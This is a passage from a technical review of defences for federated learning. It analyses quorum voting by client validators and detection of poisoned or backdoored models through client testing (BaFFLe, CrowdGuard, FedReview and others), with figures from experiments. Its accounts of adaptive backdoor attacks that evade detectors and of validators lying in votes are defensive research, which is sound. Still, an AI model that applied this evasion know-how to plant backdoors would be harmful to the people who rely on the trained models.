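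*Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that needs only an estimate of the number of malicious clients to stay robust. The rule picks the centre that minimises the sum of squared distances to the reports, with each distance capped at a cutoff. A report past the cutoff therefore doesn't pull on the centre, whereas under the older Huber method it still pulls with a fixed force. Wang and colleagues found the rule more robust than competing ones when they combined model updates on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

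In the earlier example of eight honest validators and two attackers, the rule with a cutoff of ten points would ignore the reports of 0 and 1 and recover A's honest lead of two points. But if both attackers reported B ahead by nine points, their reports would fall within the cutoff and B would win by 0.2 points, although the trimmed mean and the median would still choose A. The cutoff therefore has to suit the spread among honest clients, which Wang and colleagues estimate with a separate robust method.

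*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* takes another approach and learns each client's weight together with the global model to reduce the overall loss. Clients report their own losses, so a malicious client could try to gain weight by reporting a low one. The method therefore filters out unusual losses and caps each client's weight. Its success against plausible false losses also depended on comparing model updates, so that success is weak evidence that a server could learn good weights from validators' reports alone.

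### How many objections should reject a model

Suppose n validators, m of them malicious, vote on a single candidate model. The server rejects the model if the number of objections reaches a quorum q.

All m malicious validators may object to a good model, so q must be larger than m. They may also stay silent about a bad one, which leaves only n − m honest validators to object. Together, these conditions give

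m < q ≤ n − m

A quorum can work only if fewer than half of the validators are malicious. With ten validators, two of them malicious, any quorum from three to eight works if the honest ones never make mistakes.

Honest validators do make mistakes, especially when their test sets are small or unusual. Let r be the fraction of them that judges correctly. The other (1 − r)(n − m) may object to a good model alongside the attackers, and only r(n − m) can be relied on to object to a bad one. The rule becomes

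m + (1 − r)(n − m) < q ≤ r(n − m)

With n = 10, m = 2 and r = 0.75, two honest validators judge wrongly and six judge correctly. The quorum must be more than four and at most six, so it can be five or six.

The quorum rule comes from Andreina and colleagues, whose paper is inconsistent about what the fraction in the formula means. The paper introduces it as the share of honest clients that judge wrongly, but the formula works only if it is the share that judge correctly. Later, the paper uses it as the share that judge wrongly to estimate how many malicious validators the system can tolerate. With ten validators and half of the honest ones mistaken, the estimate is three. But under the quorum rule, no quorum works if half of the honest validators are mistaken, even when none are malicious.

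The two results differ because the estimate counts only honest validators that miss a bad model and leaves out those that object to a good one. It is better to measure these mistakes separately. If a fraction s of honest validators detects a bad model and a fraction t objects to a good one, then

m + t(n − m) < q ≤ s(n − m)

With ten validators, two of them malicious, s = 0.5 and t = 0.1, the quorum can be three or four. The vote can still work when half of the honest validators miss the attack, as long as false alarms are rare.

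These formulas treat the fractions as exact, but the number of mistakes varies from round to round. Suppose each of eight honest validators independently judges correctly with probability 0.75, and two malicious ones always vote the wrong way. If rejecting a model takes a quorum of five votes, the server accepts a bad model about 11% of the time and rejects a good one about 32% of the time. A quorum of six swaps these two rates. With 50 validators, ten of them malicious, a quorum of 25 reduces the rates to about 3% and 5%, respectively. Adding honest validators helps less if they tend to make the same mistakes.

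Andreina and colleagues suggest that the server accept a model unless q validators object, so a phone that loses its connection has the same effect as a vote to accept. If two of the eight honest validators drop out and three quarters of the other six judge correctly, only four or five will object to a bad model. With a quorum of six, the server would then accept the model, even though that quorum satisfied the rule before the dropouts.

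### Drawing validators at random

The number m in the quorum rule refers to the validators in one round, which the server usually draws at random from a larger network. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) studies this kind of sampling in training, so it sets the number of malicious clients to tolerate for each sampled group.

If M of N clients are malicious and the server draws n without replacement, the chance of getting exactly k malicious ones follows the hypergeometric distribution:

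P(k) = C(M, k) · C(N − M, n − k) / C(N, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The numerator counts the samples with k malicious clients and the denominator counts all possible samples. Adding up P(k) for every k above n/2 gives the chance of a malicious majority. For a network of 1,000 clients:

| Malicious clients in the network | Malicious majority among 10 validators | Malicious majority among 50 validators |
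|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.6% | about 1 in 5 million |
| 300 | 4.7% | 0.07% |
| 400 | 16.5% | 5.3% |

The table leaves out even splits. Counting them gives the risk mentioned earlier, about 15% for ten validators when 30% of the network is malicious.

Even a small risk of a malicious majority in each round adds up over a long training run. With 300 malicious clients and 50 validators drawn anew each round, the chance of at least one malicious majority in 1,000 rounds is about 50%. One such majority may do little harm if later rounds can repair the damage, but it may be enough to install a backdoor or spoil the final choice of model.

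The quorum rule can fail well before attackers have a majority. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 clients are malicious. A sample of ten contains one malicious client on average, but about 7% of samples contain three or more. To be safe in 99% of rounds, the server must allow for four malicious validators in ten, and with r = 0.75, no quorum then satisfies the rule. In a sample of 50, allowing for ten malicious validators is enough, and any quorum from 21 to 30 works. A larger sample helps even though the expected share of malicious validators stays the same.

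The calculation assumes that every selected client replies. If 200 of 1,000 clients are malicious and always reply, while honest phones reply half the time, a third of the replies will come from malicious clients on average. The server should draw the validators itself, after finalizing the candidate models, because attackers would volunteer more often than honest clients if clients could volunteer.

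### A vote between two candidates

Yi, You and colleagues (2023), in *Near-Optimal Resilient Aggregation Rules for Distributed Learning*, use client votes to choose between two ways of combining updates. Attackers can place their updates around the honest ones, which Yi and colleagues call a siege attack, or hide them in a biased group among the honest ones, which they call a sneak attack. A robust average that discards outliers helps against a siege attack but can make a sneak attack worse by throwing out honest updates.

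In one example, 11 clients send updates and four of them are malicious. The same 11 updates could come from either of two attacks, depending on which clients are honest. A rule that uses only the updates can't distinguish the two cases, and any rule that does better than plain averaging in one case does worse in the other.

Their server therefore prepares a candidate for each case. If it allows for f malicious clients among n, it makes the "inner" candidate by averaging the tightest group of n − f updates. For the "outer" candidate, it discards the tightest group of f updates and averages the rest. It sends both models to all clients. Each honest client measures both models' losses on a fresh batch of its own data and votes for the model with the lower loss, and the server adopts the winner.

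There are only two candidates because a third could split the honest vote. Suppose six of 11 clients are honest and two good models have similar losses. The honest clients may split three to three, while all five attackers vote for a bad third model and win despite the honest majority. If each client ranked all three models, the server could compare them in pairs, and each good model would beat the bad one 6–5. The attackers could still influence which good model won, but that would matter less. Yi and colleagues use only two candidates and don't test ranked voting.

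Yi and colleagues ran their main test with 35 clients on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in 62 classes, using 5% of its images. Each client's data came from the same distribution. Fourteen malicious clients sent corrupted updates and always voted for the model with the higher loss. The researchers tried six attacks, ran each five times, and compared two versions of their method with plain averaging and five robust rules.

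| Rule | Lowest accuracy under any of the six attacks |
|---|---|
| Two candidates, 1-center version | 62% |
| Two candidates, 1-mean version | 61% |
| Centered clipping | 20% |
| Median of each parameter | 2% |
| Trimmed mean | 2% |
| Krum | 1% |
| Plain average | 0% |
| Geometric median | 0% |

The 1-center version measures a group's tightness by the largest distance from its centre, and the 1-mean version by the sum of squared distances. Centered clipping, the best alternative, limits the length of each update.

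To show how much the vote contributed, Yi and colleagues also ran their method with the inner candidate alone. With seven of 35 clients malicious, results were similar with and without the vote under four of the attacks. Under the omniscient attack, in which attackers know the honest updates and use them to reverse the average, accuracy was 12% and 1% without the vote, and 80% and 79% with it.

With 14 malicious voters, at least 18 of the 21 honest clients must choose the better model for it to win. That is demanding, but it matters most when one candidate is badly damaged, and then even a small batch of data is likely to reveal the difference. When both candidates are good, attackers can often decide the vote, but with little loss of accuracy. Votes between two similar checkpoints would be harder to protect, and honest clients might have no reason to vote against a model with a backdoor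 that barely affects ordinary data.

Plain averaging did better in some other tests. When the attackers sent random noise, it reached 79% and the two-candidate methods 76%. With very uneven data and seven malicious clients, it did best under one of the attacks. Yi and colleagues prove error bounds for their inner averaging rules but leave a guarantee for the voting method to future work. The method also requires the server to see every update separately, which secure aggregation prevents, and to send two models to every client in each round.

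### Keeping a list when most clients are malicious

No vote can reliably choose a single model when at least half of the clients are malicious. In LiD-FL, Liu and colleagues set a weaker goal. The server keeps several models and tries to ensure that at least one is good. It needs a lower bound on g, the fraction of clients that are honest, and must keep at least 1/g models, rounded down. That means at least two models if 40% of clients are honest, five if 20% are, and one if a majority are.

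In each round, the server picks one model from its list of L and one client at random. The client trains the model further, and the server adds the result to the list, which now has L + 1 models. Every client tests all of them and votes for one. The server then removes the model with the fewest votes.

If all honest clients vote for the same model, it gets at least a fraction g of the votes. The model with the fewest votes can't have more than 1/(L + 1) of them. Since L is at least ⌊1/g⌋, g is larger than 1/(L + 1), so the server keeps the honest clients' choice. If they split their votes between several models, the server removes at most one and keeps at least one other. Vote splitting is therefore less dangerous when the server removes one loser than when it picks one winner.

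Surviving the vote doesn't make a model good, so Liu and colleagues also prove that one model on the list approaches the best possible loss. The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The clients' data are independent samples from the same distribution, and all datasets are equally large.
- The loss is smooth and strongly convex, so it has a single lowest point. This excludes ordinary neural networks.
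- The random error in each training step has limited variance.
- Each honest client's estimate of a model's loss is within a margin η of the truth with probability at least p, independently of the other clients.
- There are enough clients for the honest votes to be reliable.

Under these assumptions, the expected gap between the best model on the list and the best possible loss shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, down to a remaining error. This error grows with the noise in training and validation and with L/g, so it is larger when fewer clients are honest. Progress is also slower then, because a round is certain to help only if the server picks both the best model and an honest client. The probability of this is at least g/L, which is one in five when 40% of clients are honest and L is two, but only one in 25 when 20% are honest and L is five.

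The required number of clients can be large. For a failure probability of δ per round, it is at least

ln(1/δ) / (2(g · p^(L+1) − 1/(L+1)))

A slightly longer list of models can greatly reduce the number of clients the theorem requires. Suppose 40% of clients are honest, each loss estimate is accurate with probability 0.95, and the chance of failure over 1,500 rounds must be at most 5%. The theorem then requires more than 500 clients with the minimum list of two models, but only about 70 with three.

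The experiments had only 35 clients, so they test the method beyond what the theorem covers. Liu and colleagues split FEMNIST and CIFAR-10 evenly in distribution among the clients and made 40%, 60% or 80% of them malicious. The attackers used six kinds of corrupted update and usually voted for the model with the highest loss. The competing methods were plain averaging, a geometric median, a median of each parameter, and an average that limits the size of updates. With 60% of clients malicious, the lowest accuracies over the six attacks were:

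| Task and model | LiD-FL | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST, logistic regression | 55% | 2% |
| FEMNIST, neural network | 71% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10, neural network | 50% | 9% |

When 80% were malicious, LiD-FL's lowest accuracy on FEMNIST was 49% with logistic regression and 58% with the neural network. The neural-network figure is less certain because many entries for 80% match those for 60% exactly, including the standard deviations, which suggests a copying error.

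Attackers could also do more damage by voting at random for any model except the best one. In another test on FEMNIST with 60% malicious clients, this strategy reduced the neural network's lowest accuracy from 71% to 60%, although it was weaker in most other cases. Lists of two to five models gave similar average accuracy, and longer lists usually gave steadier results.

LiD-FL was not always the most accurate method. When malicious clients sent random noise, limiting the size of updates gave 78% accuracy on FEMNIST with the neural network, compared with 71% for LiD-FL. LiD-FL also trains on only one client's update per round, which wastes work that other clients could do. In a preliminary experiment, combining several updates before the vote improved most results but worsened some under two of the attacks.

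These accuracies are for the best model on the final list. Liu and colleagues averaged each model's test accuracy over all clients and reported the highest average. In the simulation, no client falsified these final test results, even though most clients were malicious during training. A real server couldn't choose the model this way, because the malicious majority could lie about the results.

Liu and colleagues instead suggest that each client test the final models on its own data and use one it finds acceptable. A hospital with a good test set can do this without trusting anyone else's report, and different hospitals can choose different models. But a new hospital with no labelled data still needs someone to choose for it, and a client's own tests may miss a backdoor.

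## How well has client testing caught poisoned models in experiments?

A vote protects the server only if honest validators can tell a poisoned model from a clean one. Accuracy alone rarely reveals a backdoor because the attacker tries to preserve accuracy on normal test data, as *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025) explains. Researchers measure the attack's success by backdoor accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's target class. Validators can't measure backdoor accuracy because only the attacker knows the trigger.

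In an experiment by Rieger and colleagues on CIFAR-10, nine of 20 clients sent poisoned updates. Backdoor accuracy rose from 0% to 80%, while ordinary accuracy fell only from 62.0% to 61.5%. If one model was right and the other wrong on 6% of images, the validators would need about 9,200 test images in total for the half-point drop between the clean and poisoned models to be statistically significant. Even then, they would know only that one model was slightly worse. Möllering, in *Thwarting Semantic Backdoor Attacks in Privacy Preserving Federated Learning*, calls accuracy testing ineffective against backdoors. When clients' data were unbalanced, accuracy fluctuated from round to round even without an attack, which makes a small drop even less informative.

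Client tests for backdoors therefore look for side effects of the attack.

### Testing updates in small groups

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Shielding Collaborative Learning*, based their test on a weakness of single-client attacks. Averaging dilutes every update, so the attacker has to enlarge its own. Enlarging it too much lowers the model's ordinary accuracy, but enlarging it too little fails to implant the backdoor. Möllering saw the same trade-off on CIFAR-10, where a more forceful attack produced a stronger backdoor but reduced accuracy by about 30%.

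The server shuffles each round's updates and averages them in small groups. It sends each average, called a sub-model, to several clients that didn't contribute to it. In one example, 50 updates become ten sub-models, each tested by three clients. This takes 30 downloads, or about 110 MB for a 3.67 MB model. Sending every update separately to three clients would take 150 downloads.

Grouping also makes the attack easier to detect. An update enlarged to survive averaging over a whole round is far too large for a sub-model with only a few contributors. In the experiments, a poisoned sub-model had both high ordinary accuracy and a working backdoor only when the attacker scaled the update to the size of the group. Zhao and colleagues argue that an attacker who did this would have much less success with the global model.

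They decided against letting testers report how many examples a sub-model classified correctly, because a malicious client could increase a poisoned sub-model's weight by reporting an arbitrarily large number. Instead, each tester answers yes or no for each class, so a tester who lies has no more influence than any other.

The server reduces the weight of any sub-model that testers report. If r of its e testers report a problem, the formula for its coefficient simplifies to

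c = max(0, v · (1 − 4(r − 1)² / (e − 2)²))

where v is the coefficient after a single report, which the paper sets at 0.5. With ten testers, the coefficient is 0.5 after one report, 0.47 after two, 0.38 after three, 0.22 after four, and zero from five onward. With three testers, two reports are enough to discard the sub-model.

The formula makes sense only when there is at least one report. With three testers and no reports, it gives a coefficient of zero, so the server has to treat unreported sub-models separately and give them full weight. With two testers, it divides by zero, although one of the paper's examples assigns two testers to each class.

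The coefficient of 0.5 comes from an experiment with ten sub-models, one of them poisoned. A coefficient of 0.75 didn't stop the attack, but at 0.5 one report reduced backdoor accuracy to about 15%, and two reports reduced it to 10%. The same rule also lets a single malicious tester halve the weight of a clean sub-model.

Zhao and colleagues calculated the risk from lying testers but didn't simulate it. In their example, 10 of 100 clients are malicious and each sub-model has three testers. They put the chance that a sub-model contains a poisoned update and goes to three malicious testers at 0.0003. For a group of ten updates in which exactly one is poisoned, the chance of getting three malicious testers is about 0.0007. With ten sub-models per round, a chance of 0.0003 means about three such cases in 1,000 rounds.

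False accusations would be much more common. Under the same assumptions, about 30% of entirely clean sub-models would have at least one malicious tester, and about 3% would have two or more. If every malicious tester lied, honest clients would regularly lose half or all of their influence.

Non-IID data need a further step, because a client with no pictures of cars can't judge how well a model recognises them. Clients first tell the server which classes they have enough examples of (for instance, cars if they have more than 100 pictures of them), and then test only those classes. Sub-models reveal more about individual clients than the global model does, since each contains fewer updates, so the server adds random noise to them before sending them out. Accuracy didn't fall significantly when the noise variance was below 0.003.

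The experiments covered mislabelled MNIST digits, mislabelled network traffic, and the CIFAR-10 backdoor that makes a model label certain cars as birds. Zhao and colleagues left out triggers made of added pixels, reasoning that an attacker can't alter the pictures an honest client gives the model. That is true of a hospital's own scans, but an attacker can put a sticker on a road sign.

### Comparing errors class by class

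A backdoor that makes a model label cars as birds may change the model's errors on those two classes even if overall accuracy hardly moves. Möllering tested this idea in 2019 with 100 simulated clients on CIFAR-10 and an attack in every tenth round. Ten clients checked each new model, and three objections were enough to reject it. The best version caught about 80% of the poisoned updates and rejected about 8% of the clean ones. A server with all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images did about as well, catching 78% of the poisoned updates and rejecting 6% of the clean ones. Because only one round in ten contained an attack, the clients in the best version rejected nearly as many clean updates as poisoned ones.

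The thesis led to BaFFLe, in which Andreina and colleagues replaced the original thresholds with an outlier test. Each validator receives the new model and a history of recently accepted ones. For every class, it works out two error rates on its own data:

- the share of examples that belong to the class but get another label
- the share of examples that get this label but belong to another class

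The validator then calculates how much each rate changed from one model to the next. With ten classes and two rates per class, each update produces 20 numbers, which the validator treats as a point in 20-dimensional space. Ordinary updates should form a cluster, and a poisoned one should lie outside it.

To decide whether a point is an outlier, the validator calculates its local outlier factor, which compares how crowded the area around the point is with the areas around its nearest neighbours. A factor near 1 is normal, and a higher one means the point is more isolated than its neighbours. The validator votes "poisoned" if the new update's factor is above the average for the last few accepted updates. With a look-back of 20 updates, it uses the ten nearest neighbours and averages the last five factors.

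The experiments used 100 clients on CIFAR-10 and 3,550 on FEMNIST, with unbalanced data and ten randomly chosen validators per round. One client attacked at a time. On CIFAR-10, it planted the backdoor for cars in front of stripes, which no validator had pictures of. On FEMNIST, it made the model mislabel an entire class, which is much easier to notice. The table shows the results when only clients tested updates and five votes were enough to reject one. The ranges cover three ways of dividing the data between the server and the clients.

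| Look-back | CIFAR-10: clean updates rejected | CIFAR-10: poisoned updates missed | FEMNIST: clean updates rejected | FEMNIST: poisoned updates missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 updates | 0.7–2.1% | 0–10% | 0% | 100% |
| 20 updates | 2.1–2.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 updates | 0–2.1% | 20–60% | 0% | 0–10% |

A look-back of 20 worked almost perfectly, but the choice matters a lot. At 10, the validators missed every attack on FEMNIST, even with the server's own test added. Andreina and colleagues suggest that the history was too short. At 30, the clients missed many attacks on CIFAR-10, perhaps because a longer history contains more small outliers, which make a new one look less unusual. The researchers could pick the best setting because they knew which updates they had poisoned, but a real server would have to simulate its own attacks to find it.

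The perfect scores also rest on few attacks, at most 15 per configuration (three poisoned updates in each of five runs). A test that misses 18% of attacks would still catch all 15 about one time in twenty.

In those runs, the model was already more than 90% accurate when the attacks began. The researchers also tried BaFFLe on a model at an earlier stage of training, switching the test on at round 530. Two backdoors planted before round 530 faded on their own, quickly on CIFAR-10 and more slowly on FEMNIST. The validators caught every later attack except one on FEMNIST.

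In a harder experiment, the attacker knew the test and adjusted its update until it passed on the attacker's own data. Clients testing alone missed 11.1% of these adaptive attacks under one division of the data and none under the other two. They also missed 11.1% of ordinary attacks under a different division. Since 11.1% is one in nine, each figure may come from a single missed attack. The server testing alone did worse, missing a third of the adaptive attacks under two of the three divisions. This fits Andreina and colleagues' explanation that client testing has an advantage because an attacker can't tune its update to data it has never seen.

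None of these experiments included lying validators. The paper's estimate that BaFFLe tolerates three malicious validators in ten is based on how many honest validators detected the adaptive attacks. At least five validators objected to most attacks. If the quorum is five and exactly five validators object, replacing any one of them with a malicious validator lets the attack succeed.

BaFFLe checks the combined model, so it works with secure aggregation, but it has to discard the whole round when it finds an attack. If 10% of a large network is malicious, about 65% of rounds with ten contributors include at least one attacker. If every attacker sent a poisoned update, a perfect detector would reject all of those rounds, and the honest contributors' work in them would be lost. Each validator also has to download the model history, which is about 200 MB at a look-back of 20, though compression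 could reduce it to about 20 MB.

### Looking inside the network

A backdoored network can give the same answers as a clean one on ordinary pictures, but some of its inner layers must respond differently because they contain the backdoor. Rieger and colleagues designed CrowdGuard to find these differences. The server sends each client's model separately to the other clients, and secure hardware keeps the models confidential during the test.

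Each validator runs all the models on its own examples and records the output of every layer. It then measures the straight-line distance and the angle between each model's outputs and those of the current global model. An attacker might keep one of these measures normal, but would find it harder to keep both normal in every layer.

The validator divides each distance by the same distance for its own model, which it assumes to be clean. If the ratio is ρ, the score is

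sign(ρ − 1) · (ρ − 1)²

A model that behaves like the validator's own model gets a score close to zero. Squaring makes large differences stand out. A ratio of 1.1 gives a score of 0.01, while a ratio of 1.5, which is five times as far from 1, gives 0.25.

The validator averages the scores for each class, then uses principal component analysis to compress them into one number per model. This number is the combination of scores that varies most between models, and it usually captured more than 80% of the variation. If all the models are clean, the numbers should be spread similarly above and below their median. The validator uses three statistical tests to compare the average, spread and overall shape of the two sides, and two more rules to look for individual outliers.

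If any check finds a significant difference, the validator splits the models into two clusters and marks the smaller one as poisoned. It repeats the process on the remaining models until the checks find no more significant differences or it has marked almost half of the models. Repetition helps when attackers plant several different backdoors, since one round of clustering might separate only the most obvious one.

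#### Combining the votes

Each client sends the server one vote per model. A simple majority vote on each model would leave little room for error when almost half of the clients are malicious. Suppose nine of 20 clients are malicious and accept every model. A poisoned model needs 11 objections to be rejected, so all 11 honest clients must detect it.

To combine the clients' lists of votes, CrowdGuard's server first groups similar lists into two clusters and discards the smaller cluster, which should contain the most obviously dishonest ones. It then adopts the most common remaining list. This works only if enough honest clients agree about every model, because lists that differ by even one vote count as different.

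Rieger and colleagues tested the two-stage method with simulated false votes. When all nine malicious clients accepted every model and two honest clients each missed a poisoned one, a simple majority vote caught seven of the nine poisoned models, while the two-stage method caught all nine. The method also worked when some malicious clients accepted every model and others rejected every model, a pattern that defeated two of the three clustering methods they compared it with. These tests are better evidence about the effect of false votes than the calculations for the earlier systems, although they cover only a few voting patterns.

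#### Perfect detection and its price

CrowdGuard identified every poisoned model and every clean one in almost all of its experiments on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. It did so with up to 49 malicious clients out of 100, with both pixel triggers and striped backgrounds, and with data so uneven that no two clients shared a class. Two groups of attackers using different amounts of poisoned data also didn't defeat it. When attackers tried harder to disguise their models, the backdoor became too weak to remain after averaging.

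CrowdGuard could not tell poisoned models from clean ones in the first round of training from a randomly initialised model. According to the paper's text, it accepted every model in that round, but the results table shows it rejecting every one. The failure did no lasting harm because the backdoor had no effect on a model so early in training, and detection was perfect from the next round on.

Testing 20 models took each validator an average of 29.5 seconds inside the secure hardware, compared with 18.1 seconds on an ordinary processor and 12.8 with a graphics card. (The paper also gives 25.5 seconds in one place.) If every client tests every model, the number of tests grows with the square of the number of clients, from about 400 per round with 20 clients to about 10,000 with 100. This is reasonable for hospitals with their own servers but not for a large network of phones. A server could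 use fewer validators, but it might then select a malicious majority.

### How the older systems did against a newer attack

Rieger and colleagues also tested earlier defences in the setting from the start of this section, where nine of 20 clients are attackers that keep their updates close to honest ones.

| Defence | Backdoor accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0% | 62.0% |
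| Attack without a defence | 80% | 61.5% |
| Client tests of sub-models (2019) | 100% | 61.2% |
| Krum | 100% | 63.8% |
| Median of each parameter | 0% | 10.0% |
| CrowdGuard | 0% | 62.0% |

The 2019 scheme did worse than no defence, with backdoor accuracy rising from 80% to 100%. According to the paper, the scheme looks for a loss of accuracy that this attack doesn't cause. That explains why the scheme didn't help, but not why it made the backdoor more accurate. The testers may have reduced the weight of honest updates that did badly on their data. The median removed the backdoor only by ruining the model, which was left guessing among ten classes.

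In a separate experiment, the same kind of attack reached 80% backdoor accuracy under BaFFLe and 0% under CrowdGuard. BaFFLe checks only the network's final predictions, and this attack keeps those normal on ordinary images.

These results come from researchers testing rivals to their own system, under conditions that suited the rivals badly. Zhao and colleagues assume that several clients hold each class, but in this comparison the clients held largely different classes. The BaFFLe test began at round 100, with 30 clean rounds to build up a history, whereas Andreina and colleagues waited at least 500 rounds in their own experiments because early updates vary so much. The comparison is good evidence that both older systems can fail, but not of how often they would fail with settings chosen by their own designers.

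CrowdGuard's perfect scores also come from its designers, so they need the same caution. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) describes an attack that evaded the leading defences in most of the paper's tests and still planted an effective backdoor. Defences that stop known attacks have often failed against new ones designed to evade them.

### Ranking updates by their loss

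*FedReview* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) addresses an easier problem. Its attackers want to make the model less accurate, so a test on clean data should reveal the damage. In each round, the server sends the updates to randomly chosen reviewers that didn't contribute to them. Each reviewer uses its own training data to measure the loss of every updated model, then ranks the updates from worst to best and estimates how many are poisoned.

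To estimate how many updates to remove, each reviewer finds the median loss and the median distance of the losses from it, then counts the losses that exceed the median loss by more than that distance. The server takes the median of the reviewers' counts and removes that many updates, choosing those that appear most often among the reviewers' worst-ranked.

The threshold is strict. Half of the losses lie at least the typical distance from the median, so if they are spread evenly on both sides, about a quarter will exceed the threshold even without an attack, and the server will discard two or three of ten honest updates. In experiments without an attack, FedReview still stayed within about 0.6 points of plain averaging on all four datasets and was slightly better on three. Zheng and colleagues explain that it removes low-quality honest updates as well as poisoned ones.

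In the main experiment, 20% of clients sent updates that pushed the model in the wrong direction. The "best other defence" in the table is the most accurate of four defences that need no test data.

| Dataset | Plain averaging, no attack | Plain averaging, attack | Best other defence, attack | FedReview, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 (shopping records) | 85.5% | 0.4% | 52.1% | 83.0% |
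| EMNIST (handwritten characters) | 81.1% | 2.1% | 62.8% | 78.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.8% | 10.0% | 66.2% | 84.6% |
| FEMNIST | 62.5% | 3.4% | 51.4% | 56.5% |

Malicious clients also lied when the server chose them as reviewers, ranking the poisoned updates above the honest ones. FedReview is thus one of the few systems tested against both poisoned updates and false reports about them at once. Zheng and colleagues report that it rejected all the poisoned updates in most cases as long as fewer than half of the reviewers were malicious. The malicious reviewers lied only about the ranking. Lying about the number of poisoned updates should have less effect, since a minority can't push the median count outside the range of honest counts.

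However, the attack was easy to detect because it severely damaged the model. The paper says that FedReview also substantially limits an attacker who knows how it works, but gives no figures. For non-IID data, reviewers test on a sample with equal numbers of examples from each class. In most settings, accuracy was then 2% to 4% lower than plain averaging achieved without an attack.

FedReview's experiments didn't include backdoors. A good backdoor hardly changes the loss on clean data, so reviewers would probably rank a backdoored update among the honest ones. FedReview also shows each reviewer the individual updates, which is a privacy risk that CrowdGuard needs secure hardware to avoid.

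### Newer approaches

Much recent work looks for poison in the updates themselves rather than having clients test how well a model performs. *ProtegoFed* (2026) describes analysing model parameters as the main strategy of current defences.

*FIDELIS* (2025) leaves detection to the clients but changes what they examine. Each client trains a second model, the judge, to recognise unusual updates. The client first trains on a public dataset, records how the gradients behave from one batch of examples to the next, including their average, spread and size, and summarises this in 45 numbers. The judge is an isolation forest, which flags points that are easy to separate from the rest. No single party has to supply the detector, but the public dataset must resemble the clients' data closely enough for honest updates to look normal.

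*Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) moves detection back to the server with a system called FedMAST. It calculates 22 features of each update's structure and six that track how the update drifts, and compares them across several kinds of evidence. In rounds that look reliable, the server averages the accepted updates as usual. In suspicious rounds, it combines them more cautiously and keeps the result out of the history it uses for later comparisons. This guards against an undetected attack becoming part of the standard for judging the next one, a problem BaFFLe also faces.

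FedMAST needs no trusted test data and no reports from validators, so false accuracy reports can't affect it. But the server must see every update separately, which rules out ordinary secure aggregation. The server must also recognise each client from one round to the next, though a pseudonym is enough. This is difficult in an open network, where an attacker can return under a new name.

Clients can also use tests to check on the server. In *Poison to Detect* (2025), a client adds a harmless trigger to some of its training data and later tests whether the global model responds to it. If the server averages updates honestly, the response should be diluted. If it remains strong, the server may have given that client's update too much weight. The test works because the client knows the trigger, which validators don't know when someone else has planted the backdoor.

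*When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) considers a server that plants a backdoor in the finished model. Clients can check the size of the model's last change against those of a sample of 20 earlier changes. This catches large changes but is of limited use against a server that keeps its change within the normal range.

Most of these defences assume that poison comes from malicious clients, but *ProtegoFed* points out that honest clients can also have poisoned examples in their data. This matters particularly for CrowdGuard, because each validator uses its own model as the standard for a clean one. If many honest hospitals had trained on the same poisoned public images, their own models would contain the backdoor, and a clean model could look unusual by comparison.

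## Can the server check a report without seeing the test data?

Suppose a hospital reports that a model got 372 of its 400 test examples right. The server relies on three claims: that the hospital computed the accuracy correctly, that it fixed its test set before it knew the candidate models, and that the examples and labels are genuine. A false report makes the first claim false, while a tampered test set can make the other two false even if the first is true.

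The server can use cryptography and special hardware to check whether a client computed an accuracy correctly and when it committed to its data, but not whether a scan contains the tumour named in its label.

| Method | Accuracy computed correctly | Test set fixed beforehand | Test data genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure hardware | Yes, if the hardware is sound | Only with an earlier commitment | No |
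| Commitment alone | No | Yes | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof over committed data | Yes | Yes, if the client committed early enough | No |
| Secure multi-party computation | Yes, if enough of the computers are honest | Yes, if clients hand over their data first | No |
| Range check | No, but it excludes impossible values | No | No |
| Signature from the data's source | No | No | Partly |
| Staked tokens | No, they only penalise disagreement | No | No |

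### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is a protected area of a processor. It hides its contents even from the machine's own operating system and can prove to others which program it is running. This proof is called remote attestation. Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of verifiable federated learning, give the general form of the signed statement, or quote:

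q = Sign(sk, H(code ‖ config ‖ init) ‖ nonce ‖ ud)

The symbol ‖ joins pieces of data. H is a hash function, which reduces data of any size to a short fingerprint, here of the program, its settings and the enclave's starting state. The nonce is a fresh random number from the server, which stops the client from reusing an old quote. The field ud can hold any other data. The processor signs everything with a secret key, sk. The server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the agreed test program.

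The signed statement can also include a test result. *Attestable Audits* (2025) does this for safety tests of AI models. An enclave runs the test code on a model and a dataset, then signs a statement linking the fingerprints of the model and the test to the result. A validator's enclave could sign the accuracy and example count in the same way, and the server would reject any report without a valid signature.

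A malicious client can still choose the data that go into the enclave. Rieger and colleagues therefore conclude that the enclaves on CrowdGuard's clients protect the confidentiality of the models "but not the votes' integrity", which depends on the two-stage vote described earlier.

A signature on an accuracy report at least forces a dishonest client to find data that produce the number it wants, but this may be easy. In an earlier example, a test set of 201 copies of one photograph gave model A an accuracy of 0 and model B an accuracy of 1, and an enclave would sign both numbers.

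The hardware can also fail. Rieger and colleagues assume that enclaves are secure and do not consider side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from signs such as memory use. Rizzini and colleagues note that recent attacks often weaken enclaves' guarantees. This is a particular concern for client-side validation because the client owns the machine and can attack it for as long as it likes. A client that extracted the signing key could sign any report.

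### Fixing the test set in advance

A client can commit to a test set without revealing it by sending the server a hash computed from the data and a secret random number. If the client later changes the data, the hash no longer matches. The random number stops the server from checking guesses about the data against the hash.

In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), an enclave signs a commitment to a model's private inputs before the computation starts. It hashes each item and combines the hashes into a single one, called a Merkle root. The Merkle root lets the client later reveal one item and prove that it was in the original set, which takes about ten additional hashes for a set of 1,000 examples.

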